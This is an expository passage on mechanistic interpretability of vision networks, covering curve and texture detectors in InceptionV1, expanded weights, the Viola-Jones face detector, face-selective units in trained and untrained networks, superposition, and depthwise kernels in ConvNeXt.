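The kernels in conv2d2 cover 3×3 positions, and about a quarter of the units respond to a single, longer line. In these units, the kernel slice for a channel with the matching orientation has positive weights along the line's direction. Suppose the slice for a horizontal line also had negative weights in the rows above and below. This pattern would be a vertical second derivative on pixels. On the map of a complex Gabor unit for horizontal edges, it would favour a horizontal contour through the middle row with no other contour next to it. The contour could be the border of a dark region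 or a bright one, because the conv2d1 unit doesn't distinguish between them.

Curves form over the next two layers. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and borders with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 slice that connects an early curve detector in mixed3a to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The strong positive weights in this slice form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. A small curve of similar orientation at any point along the large curve therefore increases the unit's activation. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two detectors align better.

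If the same 5×5 slice were applied to pixels, it would be a template for a bright arc on a darker background. Here it is applied to the output of the early curve detector, so the arc can be bright, dark or coloured, or a border between two textures, as long as the detector responds to it.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested separately whether the units respond to what their weights suggest. They studied unit 379 of mixed3b, which is active at only 11% of the positions in the training images. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The images that excited it strongly were mostly curves of the expected orientation, and curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation inhibited it. Weak responses were less clear-cut. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output when images were weighted by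 the size of the response. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because closer inspection revealed faint curves that the labels had missed.

Drawn curves produced the clearest results, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Angles produced weaker responses, mainly when one of their two sides lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. But barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what the unit responds to, but it is not precise enough to predict the unit's exact output.

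### A Sobel pattern that measures texture

The closest match in these layers to a textbook derivative kernel detects a change in texture rather than brightness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. In photographs, they often respond to a sharp object in front of a blurred background. They can also respond within a single object, for instance where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

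Most of the strong slices from conv2d2 to one of these units, number 110, are positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The weights in each column follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which the article compares to the Sobel filter. In the first layer, a kernel with this shape would measure how brightness changes from left to right, but here what it measures depends on what the conv2d2 channels contain.

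The conv2d2 units with the strongest weights fall into two groups, and the same two groups supply all the detectors. Units in one group respond to fine textures, and units in the other respond to coarse ones. The article checks this grouping with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a method that approximates a large table of weights as a sum of a few simple products. With two factors, the weight at position (m, n) on input channel i becomes

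w(m, n, i) ≈ S_1(m, n)·C_1(i) + S_2(m, n)·C_2(i)

The non-negative numbers C_1(i) and C_2(i) are the weights for mixing channels. S_1 and S_2 are spatial patterns whose weights can be positive or negative. Here, C_1 mixes the fine-texture channels and C_2 mixes the coarse-texture channels. In tests with synthetic textures, the responses of both mixtures depended on spatial frequency and hardly at all on orientation.

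The two spatial patterns are almost exact opposites. If S_2 is -S_1, the formula reduces to S_1 applied to the fine-texture mixture minus the coarse-texture mixture. Each unit then approximately computes a first derivative of how fine the texture is.

A small example shows how this differs from a derivative of brightness. The following row is striped on the left and plain on the right, and both halves have an average brightness of 30:

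```
Pixels                            10  50  10  50  30  30  30  30
Texture strength, |[1, -2, 1]|        80  80  60  20   0   0
[1, 0, -1] on texture strength            20  60  60  20
```

The second row shows the absolute value of the response of [1, -2, 1], which a network can compute with a pair of opposite kernels. The third row has large values around the border between stripes and plain grey. A kernel that compared the average brightness of the two halves would return zero.

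InceptionV1's architecture may partly explain why two factors describe the weights so well. Before most of its larger kernels, a 1×1 convolution mixes the input channels into a smaller number, which already resembles a factorization. But the article also recovers similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including networks without this step. Unit 181 of conv2d2 does not fit the scheme. Its slice resembles those of the ordinary fine-texture channels, even though the unit responds to a contrast between two textures and one would expect a detector to weight it in a stripe along the border.

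### Labelling the channels

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes three obstacles to interpreting weights after the first layer. The meaning of the inputs and outputs is unknown, the interactions that matter may pass through several layers, and there are too many weights to look at.

For the first obstacle, they use feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that makes a unit respond strongly. They print each slice between the images for its input and output units. They compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the values in the registers before the instructions make sense.

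The same technique can show what all the slices at one position have in common. Voss and colleagues synthesize an image for all the channel weights at each position of a car detector's kernel. The images show windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. Someone who saw only the wheel slice, with its positive weights at the bottom, could mistake it for part of a vertical derivative. The method can also mislead when the unit responds to several unrelated things at one position, because a single image cannot represent them all.

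The interpretation of a slice depends on how accurately the two units it connects are labeled. Olah estimates that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some units respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes the slices between them ambiguous. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units each respond to five unrelated patterns, the slice between them stands for 25 possible connections.

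Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for better inputs and outputs than single units. The method, a sparse autoencoder, approximates the list x of all responses at one position by

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i

Each d_i, which Gorton calls a feature, is a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and only a few of the strengths f_i(x) are large at any one position. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not classify, separates into features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. A slice on that channel therefore weights all of these at once, so no single label would be right.

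Even the well-studied curve detectors are an incomplete set. The ten units leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and Gorton found features that respond to curves in several of those gaps. One unit that responds to curves in two very different directions separates mainly into one feature for each direction and a third that still responds to both. The third weakened as the training penalty for active features increased, so it may be an artifact of the method. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic survey, but they show that a search limited to individual units would miss some curve detectors.

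### Too many weights

A 5×5 kernel over 256 input channels has 6,400 weights for a single unit in mixed3b. Voss and colleagues usually examine the largest weights first, and they do not know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the long tail of small ones.

Factorization can include more of the weights. For a quick look, Voss and colleagues reduce a unit's input channels to three factors and display them as red, green and blue, so that a hidden kernel resembles a first-layer one. The pictures show spatial structure, such as the horizontal bands in the network's last layers, but not what the structure refers to. Each colour stands for a mixture of channels and is unrelated to the colours in the image.

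The factors also have drawbacks. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, not on mixtures of units, so an exact account of the network must still describe the individual units. And if every unit has its own factors, the accounts of many units are hard to combine into one.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates the selection instead. It removes whole two-dimensional kernel slices throughout the network while trying to preserve the responses of one chosen unit or feature. It selects slices by their effect on the final response, not just by the size of their weights. The remaining slices form a much smaller network, whose connections one can diagram.

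### Multiplying weights across layers

The second obstacle, indirect interactions, arises in InceptionV1 even between neighbouring layers because of the 1×1 convolutions before its larger kernels. These intermediate channels are few and often respond to unrelated patterns, so labelling them would be difficult. Voss and colleagues skip them by multiplying the weights on either side. If v_ki is the weight from input channel i to intermediate channel k, and w_jk is the slice from k to output unit j, the combined slice is

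E_ji(m, n) = Σ_k w_jk(m, n)·v_ki

They call the result expanded weights. The method extends to any number of layers. In practice, they replace every nonlinear function with the closest linear one and compute the gradient of the later unit with respect to the earlier ones. The curve-shaped 5×5 slices described above are expanded weights, so they leave out the ReLU after the 1×1 convolution.

Expanded weights can show that many connections serve one simple purpose. Unit 208 in mixed3b combines several units that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding its weights back to conv2d2 shows that together these connections detect the absence of colour in the centre.

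But expanded weights describe the network without its ReLUs, which sometimes behaves very differently. For the two [-1, 1] kernels in the earlier table, the expanded kernel is [1, -2, 1], a second derivative, which the real pair of layers does not compute. The error is worse for units that respond to opposite patterns.

Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries between objects. Its inputs include edge detectors, colour-contrast units and high-low frequency detectors, some of which respond to fine texture on the left and others to fine texture on the right. Both kinds have positive weights, because either arrangement can indicate a boundary. Eight of the twenty mixed3b units with the strongest weights from high-low frequency detectors help detect boundaries.

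The row of stripes and plain grey shows how the cancellation occurs. Let one unit apply [1, 0, -1] to texture strength and another apply [-1, 0, 1], each followed by a ReLU, and let a boundary unit add their outputs:

| Unit | Kernel on texture strength | Stripes on the left | Stripes on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture left | [1, 0, -1] | 60 | 0 |
| Fine texture right | [-1, 0, 1] | 0 | 60 |
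| Boundary, actual response | sum after the ReLUs | 60 | 60 |
| Boundary, expanded weights | [0, 0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

The responses are for a position next to the border. According to the expanded weights, texture has no influence on the boundary unit. In the real network, fine texture on one side excites the unit through one detector and inhibits the other detector, and the ReLU prevents the inhibition from cancelling the excitation. Voss and colleagues show this for unit 89 in conv2d2, which strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, although its expanded weights to unit 345 are close to zero.

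The same thing can happen as early as the second layer. If a complex Gabor unit adds the outputs of kernels w and -w with equal weights, its expanded kernel on the pixels is zero, even though the unit responds to every edge of the right orientation.

Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient for a particular image instead. On one image, each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, so the opposite case no longer cancels the one that occurs. Another option is to find the largest gradient that any image can produce between two units. Both methods lose the main advantage of reading weights, which is that it requires no images. Factorization does not avoid the problem either. In its basic form, applied to a boundary detector, it puts both directions of texture change into one component.

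### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Despite these difficulties, researchers can check some interpretations of hidden weights, and the work on curves is the best example. If they have understood how the weights produce a curve detector, they should be able to write weights by hand that produce a similar one.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how InceptionV1's early layers detect curves. Edge units combine into short line segments, which combine into longer lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the larger shape. The researchers then created a new network with weights based on this account, without copying or training them. Olah describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights.

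The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Describing so many is possible because most of the units come in families that detect the same shape at different orientations. Rotating one unit's weights gives the weights of the next, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with a range of radii and orientations and measured the responses of both networks. Across that range, the handmade units responded much as the natural ones did. This is strong evidence for their interpretation of the main connections, because if they had mistaken the meaning of a channel or the sign of a slice, the new units would probably have responded to the wrong shapes. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the study as a representative case of mechanistic explanation, in which researchers divide a system into parts, identify what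 each part does, and may then rebuild the system as a model.

The test used drawn curves, which are much simpler than photographs, and the handmade detectors worked less well than the natural ones on varied colours and textures. The comparison also can't show that the small weights in InceptionV1 are unimportant. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many of these weights, although they found no sign of a second cause for the curve detectors' responses.

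Cammarata and colleagues could interpret a curve-shaped slice partly because they had already used drawings, photographs and synthesized images to establish what its input and output units respond to. They could then use the weights to see how the input responses led to the output response. From the shapes of the slices alone, they could not have distinguished an arrangement of small curves from an arrangement of bright pixels.

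Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, though they call their evidence for such similarities between networks anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a similar sequence in a vision transformer, which has no convolution kernels after it cuts the image into patches. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors combine into a more complex detector for the upper half of a curve.

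## Units that respond to faces

InceptionV1's curve detectors have kernel slices shaped like curves, but the kernel of a face-responsive unit doesn't look like a face. This is because a face is an arrangement of parts that is still a face after the head moves, turns or passes into shadow, and a network that responds to all these versions computes that response over many layers. Researchers therefore identify face-responsive units mainly from their responses to images.

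### A detector made of brightness differences

One older face detector consists entirely of light-dark differences that anyone can read. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, slid a window of 24×24 pixels over a grayscale image and compared the brightness of rectangles at fixed places in the window. Their simplest feature subtracts the sum of the pixels in one rectangle from the sum in an adjacent rectangle of the same size, like an enlarged [-1, 1]. Another subtracts two outer rectangles from a central one, which gives the minus-plus-minus pattern of a line kernel. (If all three rectangles are the same size, the weights are -1, 1 and -1. They don't sum to zero, so this feature also responds to uniform brightness.)

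The window can contain more than 180,000 such features, and a learning algorithm called AdaBoost selected the useful ones. In each round, it picked the feature and threshold that best separated faces from other images, then gave more weight to the misclassified examples. The first feature it selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

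Both features are easy to interpret, but neither detects a face. If the eye regions have an average brightness of 40 and the bridge of the nose 90, the second feature returns 90 - 40 - 40 = 10 per pixel. A pale post between two dark windows gives the same result. Features from the early rounds misclassified 10% to 30% of the examples. Those from later rounds misclassified 40% to 50%, which is little better than guessing.

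The decision comes from a weighted vote. Feature t outputs h_t, which is 1 for a face and 0 otherwise, and the detector reports a face if

Σ_t α_t h_t ≥ ½ Σ_t α_t, with α_t = log((1 - ε_t)/ε_t)

Here ε_t is the feature's weighted error rate in its round. A feature with a 10% error rate has about eleven times the vote of one with a 45% error rate.

With 200 features, the detector found 95% of faces and raised one false alarm for every 14,084 windows, which is too many because one photograph contains a great number of windows. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes the final version, which has 6,060 features arranged in 38 stages. A window counts as a face only if it passes every stage. The first stage has just two features and rejects about half of the non-faces while keeping nearly all the faces. If ten stages each kept 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, these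 rates would multiply, so together the stages would keep 90% of faces and about six in a million other windows. On 130 photographs with 507 faces, the full detector found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false detections.

The detector fails on some faces because its rectangles have fixed positions. Its designers observed informally that it becomes unreliable when a head tilts sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turns toward profile by more than about 45 degrees. It usually misses a face whose eyes are covered, but covering the mouth affects detection less.

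### Why one kernel is not enough

A single kernel as large as a face could serve as a template, but it would have trouble with changes of pose. The argument that ruled out a general edge detector in a single unit applies here too, because the response to an average is the average of the responses. If the response exceeds a threshold for a head facing left and for the same head facing right, it must also exceed it for a double exposure of the two. Averaging in more positions and poses produces an oval blur, which the unit must also respond to. Such a template can still be useful, since these blurs are rare in photographs, but its response doesn't guarantee that the parts of a face are properly arranged.

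Units in deeper layers avoid this limit because ReLUs separate them from the pixels. Their kernels are also small. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, each unit has a 3×3 kernel with 192 slices, and neighbouring positions in its input lie 16 pixels apart in the image. Nine weights are too few to draw a face, but they can specify where its parts should be. Here are two slices of an invented face unit:

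```
Eye channel      Mouth channel
 1   0   1        0   0   0
 0   0   0        0   0   0
 0   0   0        0   1   0
```

Suppose each input channel outputs 1 where it detects its part and 0 elsewhere, and the unit's bias is -2. Two eyes above a mouth give 3 - 2 = 1. Two eyes alone give 0, and so do two eyes with the mouth one position too high. The unit responds to a face, although one slice of its kernel is a pair of dots and the other is a single dot. Real units tolerate more movement of the parts, partly because their input units already respond to a part over a range of positions.

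### From eyes to dog heads in InceptionV1

Units that detect parts of faces appear surprisingly early in InceptionV1. Its fourth layer, mixed3a, contains eye detectors, which combine small curves and circles from the previous layer. The fifth, mixed3b, contains crude detectors for very small heads and others for parting fur. These labels are provisional, and a unit's correlation with an object can suggest the wrong label. For example, unit 372 of mixed3b correlates best with cats but appears to detect left-oriented whiskers.

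Later layers combine such parts into whole heads. Olah and colleagues traced through four layers how the network builds a unit that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, so the network has many dog units. Over three layers, one series of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image series responds to heads facing right. The two series inhibit each other at each step. Units in the last step receive positive weights from both series.

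A simplified version represents the inhibition as subtraction. Let L be the strength of the evidence for a left-facing head and R the strength for a right-facing one. The left unit computes max(0, L - R), the right unit computes max(0, R - L), and the head unit adds their outputs.

| Image | L | R | Left unit | Right unit | Head unit | L + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
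| Head facing right | 10 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Jumble of eyes, fur and snouts | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A unit that added all the evidence, as in the last column, would respond most strongly to a mixture of the two orientations. The head unit responds to either orientation but not to the mixture. The complex Gabor units work the same way.

The real circuit is less strict, because parts of a head can also affect the later head units more directly. Its slices still show spatial order. In units for a head with a neck, the positive weights for the head lie only on the side where the head belongs. At the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which brings the snouts to the same point.

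The weights support the claim that the unit detects heads rather than, say, fur, since detecting fur alone would not require two mirrored series. Synthesized images and photographs that excite the unit also support this claim. But Olah and colleagues give no error rates for the dog-head unit, and they left the most direct test, editing the weights and checking for the predicted change, for later work.

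### A face unit trained without labels

The best-known face unit comes from a network trained without labels. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) describe the network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained it on one 200×200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines.

The network has three stages, each with three steps. The first step applies linear filters to small regions of its input. The second takes the square root of the sum of squares of neighbouring filter outputs, which removes their signs, as an absolute value would. The third adjusts each value for the average and contrast of the values around it. Each stage was trained to reconstruct its own input while keeping most of the second step's outputs small. The filters have different weights at different places, so the network is not convolutional,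 and each unit covers only one region of the image.

Le and colleagues then looked for a unit that could separate 13,026 photographs of faces from 23,974 other images. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the best threshold. The table compares the best unit with several alternatives.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calling every image a non-face | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% |
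| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training on frames without faces | 72.5% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% |
| Best unit without the contrast step | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

For the linear filters, Le and colleagues cut 100,000 patches at random from the training images and compared each patch with each test image by cosine similarity. The best filter was only nine percentage points more accurate than guessing. A filter trained for the task might have done better.

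At 81.7% accuracy, the unit misclassifies about 6,800 of the 37,000 images, so "face detector" overstates how well it detects faces. The accuracy is also slightly inflated because the unit and threshold were chosen using the test images. The random network's best unit and threshold were chosen the same way, but that unit reached only 67.0%.

It is unclear whether the unit responds to faces or to something that accompanies them. The face photographs came from one collection and the other images from ImageNet, so the two groups could differ in framing, background or colour. The experiment without faces partly addresses this. Le and colleagues used a separate face detector to remove every training frame in which it found a face, and the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, below that of the best linear filter. The unit evidently depends on training images that contain faces, but removing those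 frames also removes many of the bodies, clothes and rooms that appear with faces.

The unit's response was robust when faces were enlarged, shifted or turned in depth, although each of these tests used only ten faces or ten sequences of a turning head. The image computed to excite the unit most, among all images of the same norm, looked like a face. The same network also contained a unit that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with about 77%.

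### What replaced looking at kernels

Among images of a fixed norm, the one that most strongly activates a first-layer unit is the unit's kernel. No kernel gives this image for a unit many layers deeper, so Le and colleagues searched for it. Researchers now have several methods for seeing what deeper units respond to, as they can for first-layer units by printing the kernel.

The simplest way to see what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and display the ones that produce the largest responses. These photographs show what excites the unit, but not which part of each one matters. A deconvolution method that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2013 traces a response back to the pixels and highlights the regions responsible for it.

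Feature visualization starts from an image x, which need not be a photograph, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the response a(x) fastest, which is the gradient ∂a/∂x. For an active first-layer unit, this gradient is the kernel, whatever the image, but for a deeper unit it depends on which ReLUs the current image activates. The direction therefore changes as the image changes, and different starting images can lead to different results.

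Left to itself, the procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive patterns that excite the unit but look like nothing in particular. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, therefore followed each step of size η with a correction r:

x ← r(x + η·∂a/∂x)

They tried four corrections. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, another blurs the image, a third sets pixels with small values to zero, and the fourth sets pixels to zero if they contribute little to the response. Measuring a pixel's contribution exactly would require running the network again without that pixel, so they estimated it by multiplying the pixel's value by the gradient of the response with respect to that pixel.

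These corrections make the pictures easier to recognize, but they also affect what the pictures can show. If a unit responds mainly to fine texture, repeated blurring removes part of that texture from the picture. A recognizable face in the picture shows that a face-like pattern can excite the unit, but the unit may also respond to other patterns.

### A face channel in a network with no face class

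Yosinski and colleagues applied these methods to a network almost identical to AlexNet. They trained it on ImageNet, which has no class for faces, although many of its photographs contain them. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13×13 map of responses. They displayed these maps live while someone moved in front of a webcam.

Channel 151 kept responding to the person's face as its size, pose, lighting and surroundings changed. The nine training images that produced the strongest responses all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they provide partial information about the classes it was trained to recognize. They also found channels that responded to text, flowers and fruit.

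Moving around in front of a camera can quickly rule out some correlates. For instance, if the channel responded to a particular background, it would stop responding when the background changed. But this evidence is qualitative. Yosinski and colleagues report no error rate for the channel, no test with the parts of a face rearranged and no comparison with a random network. The channel also responds to cats and lions, so it is unclear how broad the category is.

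The images that excite a channel most may not show everything it responds to. Channel 2 in the same layer responds most to dog faces, but in one webcam picture it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesized images partly revealed the response to flowers, but the top nine photographs and their deconvolutions contained no flowers. If dog faces always excite a channel somewhat more than flowers do, and the training set contains plenty of dogs, flowers will never reach the top nine.

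Olah and colleagues treat synthesized images and photographs as complementary. Everything in a synthesized image is there because it raised the unit's response, so the image is evidence of what makes the unit respond. Photographs that produce weaker responses, as well as those that produce strong ones, can reveal a second cause. For simple patterns, researchers can also draw test images and rotate them in small steps, as they did with the curve detectors. Doing the same for heads requires a three-dimensional model, so following the weights may be less work than making the test images.

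### Face-selective units in untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported preferences for faces in copies of AlexNet with random weights, whereas all the cases above assume that a network has to learn such a preference. They showed each network 200 grayscale images in each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Brightness, contrast, size and position were similar across categories.

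Each position in a channel counts as a separate unit, which gives 13 · 13 · 256 = 43,264 candidates in the fifth convolutional layer. A unit was classed as face-selective if its mean response to faces was significantly higher than its mean response to every other category (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of about 250 units met this criterion, or 0.6% of the layer. The first two layers had almost no face-selective units.

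In tests of some obvious objections, Baek and colleagues found that the selected positions responded less to scrambled faces, and to distorted faces that kept only the texture, than to intact faces. The positions also responded more to new faces from four other sets, including computer-generated faces, than to images of other things. Upside-down faces produced weaker responses than upright ones. A simple classifier given only the outputs of 465 face-selective positions separated faces from other images almost as well as one given the whole layer.

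A significant difference between averages can be small, however. Baek and colleagues measured selectivity by

FSI = (mean response to faces - mean response to non-faces) / √((σ_f² + σ_n²)/2)

where σ_f and σ_n are the standard deviations of the two sets of responses. Suppose that the means are 12 and 10 and both standard deviations are 4. The index is then 0.5. If the responses follow bell curves, a random face produces a larger response than a random non-face only about 64% of the time. With 200 images in each group, the difference between the means is still five times its standard error, so it easily passes a test at P < 0.001.

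Random kernels also respond differently to any two sets of pictures that differ consistently, whether or not one set shows faces. Among the positions that Baek and colleagues studied in detail, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. They also tested the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found selective positions for 39, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Classes whose images produced tightly clustered responses tended to have more selective positions. Their explanation is that objects with a simple, consistent layout stand out even after random filtering. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) tests for similar preferences for nine kinds of object, such as monitors, beds and chairs.

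All 169 positions in a channel use the same weights, yet Baek and colleagues found that their selectivity for faces differed, and no particular kernel produced most of the face-selective positions. The selectivity must therefore depend partly on where the parts of a centred face fall relative to the position, so it cannot be read from the kernel alone. However, they also found that individual positions remained face-selective across a fairly wide range of shifts, sizes and rotations.

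### Tests with new images

Two studies from 2026 repeated the search for face units in untrained networks, using stricter checks, and neither found robust ones. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, selected units that responded more to faces than to objects and scenes in one set of images. They then tested the same units on two other sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. The preference for faces carried over in eight ResNet-50s trained without labels, where about 3.6% of the units in the final stage were face-selective, but not in an untrained ResNet-50. Candidate units from the trained networks' earlier layers failed the test, much like those in the untrained network.

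Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, required the difference between a unit's responses to faces and to every other category to exceed seven times its standard error. The invented unit with an index of 0.5 would fail, because its difference is five times the standard error. None of the 20 untrained networks they tested, from four architectures, had units that met the criterion for faces, bodies or scenes. At a threshold of three, some units qualified, but their preferences did not consistently hold for new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty present these results as a direct contrast with earlier claims.

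The disagreement may come largely from the choice of test images. Baek and colleagues' four additional sets contained only faces, whereas the later studies also replaced the images of other things. A unit that happens to respond weakly to one collection of chairs and horns can prefer all sorts of faces to that collection, yet lose the preference when other objects are used. Since units in random networks can show a significant preference for faces in one set of images, such a preference is not enough to show that a trained unit detects faces unless it is also tested on another set.

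Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the label "face-selective" covers both units that respond only to faces and units that respond to everything, but slightly more to faces. Janini and Cichy found that the face-selective units in all eight of their trained networks responded more to rounded textures, such as bubbles, than to rectilinear ones, such as metal gratings, and more to rounded objects than to angular ones. Roundness contributes to these units' response, but they are not simply roundness detectors, because they still preferred faces to other categories.

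The face-selective region of the human brain has the same preference for rounded shapes, and both studies compared its responses with those of the networks. Janini and Cichy averaged responses within each of 40 kinds of image and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between the brain region and the networks, or 0.59 without faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 individual photographs. The brain responses agreed almost perfectly from person to person, but their best trained network fell short of that agreement by 0.32. The two results are compatible because averaging over many images of one kind hides differences between individual images.

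Training doesn't always strengthen a preference for faces either. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet, the average selectivity of its face-selective positions fell below that of the untrained network. It rose above that level only when they added faces as a class. Both kinds of training left fewer selective positions, which they interpret as a loss of weakly tuned ones. Their averages include every position that passes the test for selectivity, so they don't contradict the finding of a single strong face channel in a similar network.

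### Units that respond to several things

The dog-face channel's response to flowers may be more than a stray error, since some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a clear example in InceptionV1, where unit 55 of the late layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthesized images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny front of a car as separate patterns. This suggests that the unit isn't responding to a shared feature, such as two round shapes side by side that could be either eyes or headlights.

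A possible reason is that a layer can represent more patterns than it has units. InceptionV1 has a unit in mixed4c that responds to cars, but the next layer spreads the information about cars across several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

Different patterns can share units as long as they rarely occur together. Suppose three units A, B and C each respond with a value of 1 to a different kind of dog, and a car gives 0.5 in all three. A later unit can detect cars by computing ReLU(A + B + C - 1), and another can detect the kind of dog that A responds to by computing ReLU(A - B - C).

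| Image | A, B, C | Car unit | Dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First and second kinds of dog together | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The later units correctly distinguish a single dog from a car, so three units can represent four patterns. But two dogs together produce a stronger response in the car unit than a car does, and the dog unit fails to respond to the dog it should detect. If such pairs are rare in the training images, these errors may harm the network's performance less than reserving a unit for cars would.

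Larger layers can represent many more patterns. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Patterns that use nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another only slightly.

In the example, the car unit's positive weight on A looks like a connection from dogs to cars. The weight makes sense only in combination with those on B and C, because all three units respond at half strength to a car. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, such as the one Gorton trained on InceptionV1, to look for such patterns across a whole layer. A face could also correspond to a combination of units, none of which would look like a face detector by itself.

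## Derivative-shaped kernels at every depth in ConvNeXt

In InceptionV1, a single unit can have hundreds of kernel slices, and a reader has to interpret them together. ConvNeXt has only one spatial kernel per channel, and these kernels look orderly from the first block to the last. Many are single spots, and others have a negative half and a positive half, like a first derivative. They are the main evidence against the view that kernel shapes become unreadable with depth.

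### One spatial kernel per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate slice for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise-separable layer splits the work into two steps. The depthwise convolution filters each channel i with its own kernel k_i:

z_i(r, c) = Σ_m Σ_n k_i(m, n) · x_i(r + m, c + n)

A 1×1 convolution, also called a pointwise convolution, then mixes the channels at each position:

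y_j(r, c) = b_j + Σ_i v_ji · z_i(r, c)

Together, the two steps equal an ordinary convolution with slices w_ji = v_ji·k_i. Every output channel therefore applies the same spatial pattern to input channel i and can change only its strength and sign. With 7×7 kernels and 96 input and 96 output channels, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights. The depthwise-separable layer has 13,920, of which 4,704 are spatial.

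This restriction may be why the shapes stay recognizable. In an ordinary layer, each slice can blend several patterns in its own proportions, whereas a depthwise layer can't store a different blend for each output. For example, 0.7 times [-1, 0, 1] plus 0.5 times [1, -2, 1] is [-0.2, -1.0, 1.2], which looks like neither a first nor a second derivative.

In a ConvNeXt block, layer normalization follows the depthwise step and normalizes the values at each position using their mean and standard deviation across channels. The block then applies two 1×1 convolutions with a smooth variant of the ReLU between them, and adds the result to its own input. Of these steps, only the depthwise convolution combines values from different positions.

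The Tiny version of ConvNeXt V2, the successor to ConvNeXt, has 18 blocks in four stages of 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels. Each block has one 7×7 kernel per channel, for a total of 6,624 kernels. By the last stage, a photograph 224 pixels wide has shrunk to a 7×7 map, the same size as the kernel. Neighbouring positions in that map lie 32 pixels apart in the image, so a difference kernel there compares whole regions of the photograph.

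### Sorting a million kernels by shape

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected depthwise kernels from many networks trained on ImageNet, with over a million each of sizes 5×5 and 7×7. They left out the networks' first layers, which are ordinary convolutions. They subtracted each kernel's mean weight, scaled the result to unit length and trained an autoencoder on the resulting kernels. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Here the code was a single number between 0 and 1, so all the shapes the decoder could produce lay along one continuous curve.

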